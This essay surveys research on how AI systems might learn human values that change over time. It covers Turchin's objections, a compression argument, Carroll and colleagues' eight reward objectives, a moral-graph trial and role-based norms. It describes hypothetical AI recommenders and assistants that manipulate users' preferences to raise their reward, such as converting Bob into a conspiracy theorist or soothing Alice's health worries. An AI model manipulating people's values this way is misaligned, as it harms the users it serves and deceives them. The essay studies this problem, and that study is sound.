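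The method also works best in easy cases, where it is least needed. A scorpion in the bedroom is bad for health, sleep and peace of mind and has almost nothing in its favour, so rough guesses about a person's values are enough. Ruth's overtime shift is harder to judge because it earns money for her son's upbringing but makes her miss his play. The formula can add these effects together only after someone has said how much the money and the disappointment are worth on the same scale. It can show Ruth's learner which considerations conflict, but not which should take priority.

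Ruth's eventual choice implies an exchange rate only for that evening, so it does not show that she has a stable one.

### Turchin's mountain

Alexey Turchin, who writes about AI safety, doubts that values exist as separate things that can be counted. He compares them to the summits of a mountain. One observer sees a single mountain, and another who looks more closely sees two or three. He argues that values are likewise descriptions that observers find useful, and that nobody has found a brain region that stores them as rules.

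Turchin adds that descriptions of people's values predict behaviour poorly. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, students at a theological seminary passed a man who seemed to need help on their way to give a talk. About 10% of those in a hurry stopped for him, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. An observer would have predicted their behaviour better from how late they were than from the fact that they were seminarians who valued kindness. If someone says "I like poetry", we don't know whether they write it every day or read it twice a year. He thinks that anyone who tried to fill in all such details would end up describing the whole brain.

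He accepts that people's descriptions of their preferences reflect something real, and that a list of values might predict 80% of someone's choices, which would be accurate enough for a shop. But he doubts that such a list would hold up in the extreme cases that matter for a powerful machine.

The choice between descriptions depends less on the observer than the mountain comparison suggests. Once surveyors agree that a summit must rise at least 100 metres above the ground between it and its neighbours, the number of summits is a fact. For behaviour, one such standard is how much a description shortens the record of what someone did. Suppose Ruth makes a series of choices between two options, and each choice takes one bit to record. If a description predicts her choices, we need to record only the corrections to its predictions, but we must also count the length of the description. Suppose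 also that ten weights predict 85% of her choices, 200 weights predict 95%, and each weight takes 6.6 bits.

| Description | Total bits for 1,000 choices | Total bits for 100,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 weights | 676 | 61,050 |
| 200 weights | 1,615 | 29,969 |

For 1,000 choices, ten weights give the shortest record, and 200 give a longer record than using none. For 100,000 choices, 200 weights are best. The right level of detail therefore depends on how many choices there are to explain, and two observers with the same data and options would agree on it.

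This answers the objection that the number of values depends on the observer, but Turchin still has a good point. The description that best predicts behaviour isn't necessarily a list of values, because some of the 200 weights might represent things like tiredness. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that prediction alone can't separate what a person values from what keeps them from acting on it.

### Few kinds, many trade-offs

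The 10 weights and the 200 could both be accurate descriptions of someone with ten values. If each value can be at stake to a low, medium or high degree, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations. If Ruth gives each value a fixed weight, ten numbers determine every choice among them. If the importance of each value also depends on which others are at stake, describing her judgements takes another 45 numbers, one for each pair. If her judgements follow no pattern at all, it takes a separate number for every combination, even though she still has only ten values.

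Berlin wrote in the New York Review of Books that values must yield to one another in varying degrees in specific situations, and that "the concrete situation is almost everything". The kidney interviews suggest that choices depend less on the situation than this, because some participants used short rules, although fixed weights can't express those rules.

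## Arguments over whether a learner should treat values as fixed

The weights that describe what Ruth values this year may not describe what she values in ten years, however many weights there are. A machine that serves her for a decade could keep to the values it learned first, update them as she changes, or try to judge which changes are improvements.

### Why a learner might need a fixed target

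More data improves an estimate only if the quantity stays the same. Suppose the weight Ruth gives to leisure falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.3 over ten years. A learner that averages all her choices will estimate about 0.5, which was right only around the fifth year. The learner can correct for this by giving recent choices more influence or by estimating how fast the weight is falling. It then converges on a pattern of change instead of a single number.

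Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, sets out an argument, with roots in Aristotle and Hume, that no system can learn its final goals. To learn a goal, a system would have to correct it against some measure of success, and that measure would then be its final goal. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, learned to value its queen because keeping the queen usually helps to win. It would still sacrifice the queen for a checkmate, and its goal of winning never changed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts the argument but replies that a machine can still learn what its goal requires. He imagines a machine whose goal is to realise the values described inside an envelope. The goal stays fixed while the machine's guesses about the contents improve.

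This argument concerns the machine's goal and leaves open how it should treat Ruth's values. A machine with the fixed goal "do what Ruth values at the time" could follow her values through any number of changes, but it would also have a reason to change them. Petersen calls adjusting what one wants to match what one has "thinkful wishing", as when someone decides that the grapes out of reach were probably sour. A machine that has to satisfy Ruth has an incentive to make her want what she already has, just as a machine that can revise its own goals has an incentive to adjust them to match what it has.

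*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food but later asks for fast food anyway. An assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified. Holding the assistant to her first request would prevent this.

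### Growth, error and manipulation

A rule that holds people to their first requests also blocks changes they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his current preferences. If he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have questioned them on his own. People also try to change their own values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention someone who practises an art form to appreciate it better. In the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord (2024) similarly objects to averaging people's values. He argues that people learn what matters to them as they meet new situations, and that averaging cuts off this learning.

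A record of someone's values before and after a change doesn't show whether the change was growth, error or manipulation. One test is whether the change would survive better information. If Ruth stops caring about her hospital because of a false rumour, correcting the rumour should restore her loyalty, so a learner can treat the change as an error. The test doesn't help when the old and new values are equally well informed.

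A learner could also check whether the person approves afterwards. Alice would pass this test, but so might people who have lowered their hopes to fit an oppressive environment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this case from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Asking for approval beforehand avoids the problem, but it excludes growth that the person couldn't have imagined. Or the learner could look at what caused the change, and accept changes that result from argument and experience but not from deception. That is probably the most useful test, but many kinds of influence, such as flattery or constant reminders, fall in between. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate from illegitimate change.

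### A year of pottery

Suppose Ruth likes to spend her free evenings resting, but she would come to love pottery if she trained as a potter for a year. The table shows how she would rate a year of each activity now and after training.

| Activity for a year | Ruth now | Ruth after training |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 6 | 4 |
| Training | 2 | 5 |
| Pottery | 3 | 9 |

A learner has to recommend either two years of leisure or a year of training followed by a year of pottery. Its recommendation depends on whose ratings it uses.

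| Whose ratings count | Leisure for two years | Training, then pottery | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Leisure |
| Ruth at the end | 6 + 6 = 12 | 5 + 9 = 14 | Training |
| Ruth in each year | 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 + 9 = 11 | Leisure |

In the second row, the learner's choice of plan also determines which tastes Ruth uses to judge the result. If she rests, she never becomes a potter, so she judges it by today's tastes. The third row depends on how far ahead the learner looks. Over three years, leisure earns 18 and pottery earns 2 + 9 + 9 = 20, so the recommendation switches to training.

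These ratings of activities don't show whether Ruth wants to become someone who loves pottery, which a learner must know if it allows only changes she would endorse beforehand. She might want that even though pottery bores her now, in which case the learner should recommend training. If she doesn't, it shouldn't recommend training, even though she would have been glad of it afterwards.

### Eight objectives

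Carroll and colleagues give this problem a formal treatment. They start from the standard model of states, actions and rewards, but replace the single reward function with a family of them. Each belongs to a "cognitive state" θ, which includes anything about the person that affects their evaluations. The machine's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Writing R(θ, s, a) for how a person in cognitive state θ rates action *a* in situation *s*, three of their objectives are:

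- Initial reward: the sum over time of R(θ₀, sₜ, aₜ)
- Real-time reward: the sum over time of R(θₜ, sₜ, aₜ)
- Final reward: the sum over time of R(θ_H, sₜ, aₜ), where *H* is the last step

These correspond to the three rows for Ruth. The researchers compare eight objectives and find that each one either encourages influence that people may not want or makes the machine too cautious to be very useful.

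| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It locks in old values and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the machine | The machine can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them |
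| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the machine leaves their development unchanged | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | It still permits quick manipulation and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version the person could become | It may permit only inaction |

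Real-time reward can favour changing a person's values, as in the example of Bob. He gives 10 points to each step on which a recommender system leaves him alone and −100 to being shown a conspiracy theory. After seeing one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives each further one 100 points. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 points and converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, when a machine can change a person once and irreversibly, it will always do so if it looks far enough ahead and the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it. Ruth's case meets this reward condition, since pottery earns 9 a year and leisure earns 6.

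Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because a recommender system can get an immediate click from a misleading headline without accounting for the trust it loses later.

A machine that counts only people's initial values can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would then rate each step at −10 points. The example is also a problem for a learner that relies on prior approval, because Derek would have approved of the change.

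The last objective in the table, which the researchers propose themselves, allows the machine to act only if every version of the person would rate the outcome at least as highly as if the machine had done nothing. For Ruth, it rules out the training plan, because her present self rates the plan at 5 and leisure at 12. This protects her from manipulation, but it also stops a machine from ever recommending something a person would come to prefer only after changing.

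Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula of this kind could avoid all eight problems. They use a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. When Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, she dislikes her AI personal trainer nudging her to exercise, but once she is energised she wants the nudges. Many people would think it wrong to convert Bob and reasonable to nudge Diana, yet any rule that uses only the numbers must treat them alike.

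This result is convincing for a learner that has only the numbers, but a record of how each change happened, or of what Bob and Diana think about being changed, would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could let people rate changes in their own reward functions directly. Their definition of influence also relies on a baseline in which the machine does nothing, and doing nothing isn't neutral if advertisers and friends are already influencing Ruth.

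### A map of wiser values

If a learner can't use numbers to tell growth from manipulation, it could ask people which changes they regard as growth. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collect such judgements in a "moral graph". Each point is a value, and each arrow shows that people consider one value wiser than another in a particular context.

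"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" defines a value more narrowly than psychologists do, as a set of things a person attends to when choosing and considers part of living well. One person's honesty might involve noticing doubts about the evidence, and another's noticing how a listener could misunderstand, so the paper counts these as two values. To identify a participant's values, a chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews them about a difficult request, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about abortion. If the participant answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made or people they admire. It then writes a "values card" that the participant can edit.

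To find the arrows, GPT-4 picks pairs of values and writes a story in which someone moves from one to the other. Participants say whether the person became wiser. The researchers define the new value as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that context, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else. They add an arrow to the graph if most participants agree that the person became wiser. They then rank the values with PageRank, a method designed for web pages. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, the support for B also counts towards C.

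The trial involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, who took a median of 15 minutes. It produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, and 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. "Informed autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgements came in but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts first. This is promising, but it concerns one value that came up in about 13 of 60 conversations.

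Participants selected cards written for a different request about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). The researchers conclude that the values apply beyond the situations that produced them, but the result could also mean that people approve of almost any card that sounds considerate.

The main objection is that participants only partly decide what counts as wiser. The researchers supplied the definition, and GPT-4 chose which pairs to compare and wrote stories intended to make each move from one value to another look like a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by writing stories in both directions for the same pair and seeing whether participants still agreed on which value was wiser. A graph built in Nigeria or China might also have different arrows, and the method does not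 resolve cycles, in which each value is judged wiser than the next and the last is judged wiser than the first.

The graph wouldn't help much with Ruth's move from leisure to pottery either. The researchers distinguish gains in wisdom from shifts in focus, where someone decides that something fundamentally different is important. Ruth's move looks like a shift in focus, unless pottery teaches her what she wanted from her free evenings all along. Because approval can change too, a learner that kept using the same graph would treat people's judgements about growth as fixed, instead of their values.

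The 2024 trial produced the graph but did not train a model on it. Klingefjord and colleagues outlined how to do this and said they were training a model on a new, larger graph, but they had not yet tested whether people would prefer the resulting chatbot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have since cited the method as an early step towards training assistants on principles instead of preferences.

### Norms for a role

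Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose changing an AI system's target to the norms suited to its social role, such as the rules of the road for a self-driving car. They point out that developers already do something like this when they ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. A general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, which includes admitting uncertainty about what a person wants, helping with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and respecting other people.

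Such an assistant wouldn't have to choose between the present Ruth and the potter she might become, so it wouldn't need a formula for weighing one against the other. It could tell her that many people come to enjoy the craft after a dull first year, suggest a weekend class, and leave the decision to her. She might choose well or badly.

The researchers' ideal assistant lets values grow in "normatively acceptable" ways and avoids manipulation, but this definition relies on the very distinction in dispute. An assistant that mentions the weekend class once is informing Ruth, and one that mentions it every evening is probably manipulating her, but somebody has to decide where the line falls. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have everyone affected negotiate the norms. Letting people decide instead of a learning algorithm is an improvement if the negotiation is fair. However, companies that build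 assistants and profit from their use will have more influence over the negotiation than most of their users.

People may also fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow the norms people would hypothetically accept, and that disagreement matters little when a system affects hardly anyone but its user. The second reply works for Ruth's evenings but not for systems that do serious harm to others, for which the researchers offer only some hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards. The first reply brings back the original problem, because predicting what people would accept requires a model of what they value. An assistant with agreed norms still has to learn each user's preferences.

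### What a stable list would settle

The dispute looks smaller once we separate changes in reward functions from changes in values. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from them at the time. They accept that current methods would pick up hunger, mood and false beliefs as well as values. Someone may rate breakfast lower after eating it, which could change their reward function even though their values are the same.

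Suppose the list of values is stable, as the panel studies suggest, and only the weights change. Leisure scores 8 for pleasure and 2 for self-direction, while pottery scores 3 for pleasure and 8 for self-direction. If Ruth gives pleasure a weight of 0.7 and self-direction 0.3, leisure is worth 6.2 and pottery 4.5. If the weights swap, leisure is worth 3.8 and pottery 6.5. Changing only the weights can therefore reverse the recommendation, and the learner still has to select which weights to act on.

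But a fixed list limits what a machine could make Ruth want. Suppose a gambling app scores 7 for pleasure and 1 for self-direction. Leisure scores higher on both, so it would be her better option under any positive weights. A sociable evening class that scored 9 and 4 would beat leisure on both, so a machine could recommend it whatever positive weights she came to have. The rule that a machine must benefit every version of a person would then allow much more than inaction.

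This protection fails if the machine can change how Ruth applies her values, for example by persuading her that gambling is a form of independence or will pay for her son's education. The second claim is false, and a learner could correct it. But facts can't settle every such change. When people who have always valued equality come to think that it requires equal treatment of women, their list of values stays the same, and they may not have learned any new fact. Most of them regard the change as progress, and a learner that kept applying equality the old way would be mistaken.

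So a stable list of values would settle much of the dispute about extreme manipulation, but not the disputes about trade-offs or what a value requires. How much those remaining disputes matter depends on how quickly people change and how long the machine acts before checking with them. The weights people give their values seem to drift slowly, so an assistant that plans Ruth's evenings for a month could treat hers as fixed and ask her again at the end. That works only if the assistant hasn't influenced her answer. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining on Bob's new preferences wouldn't help him, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories.
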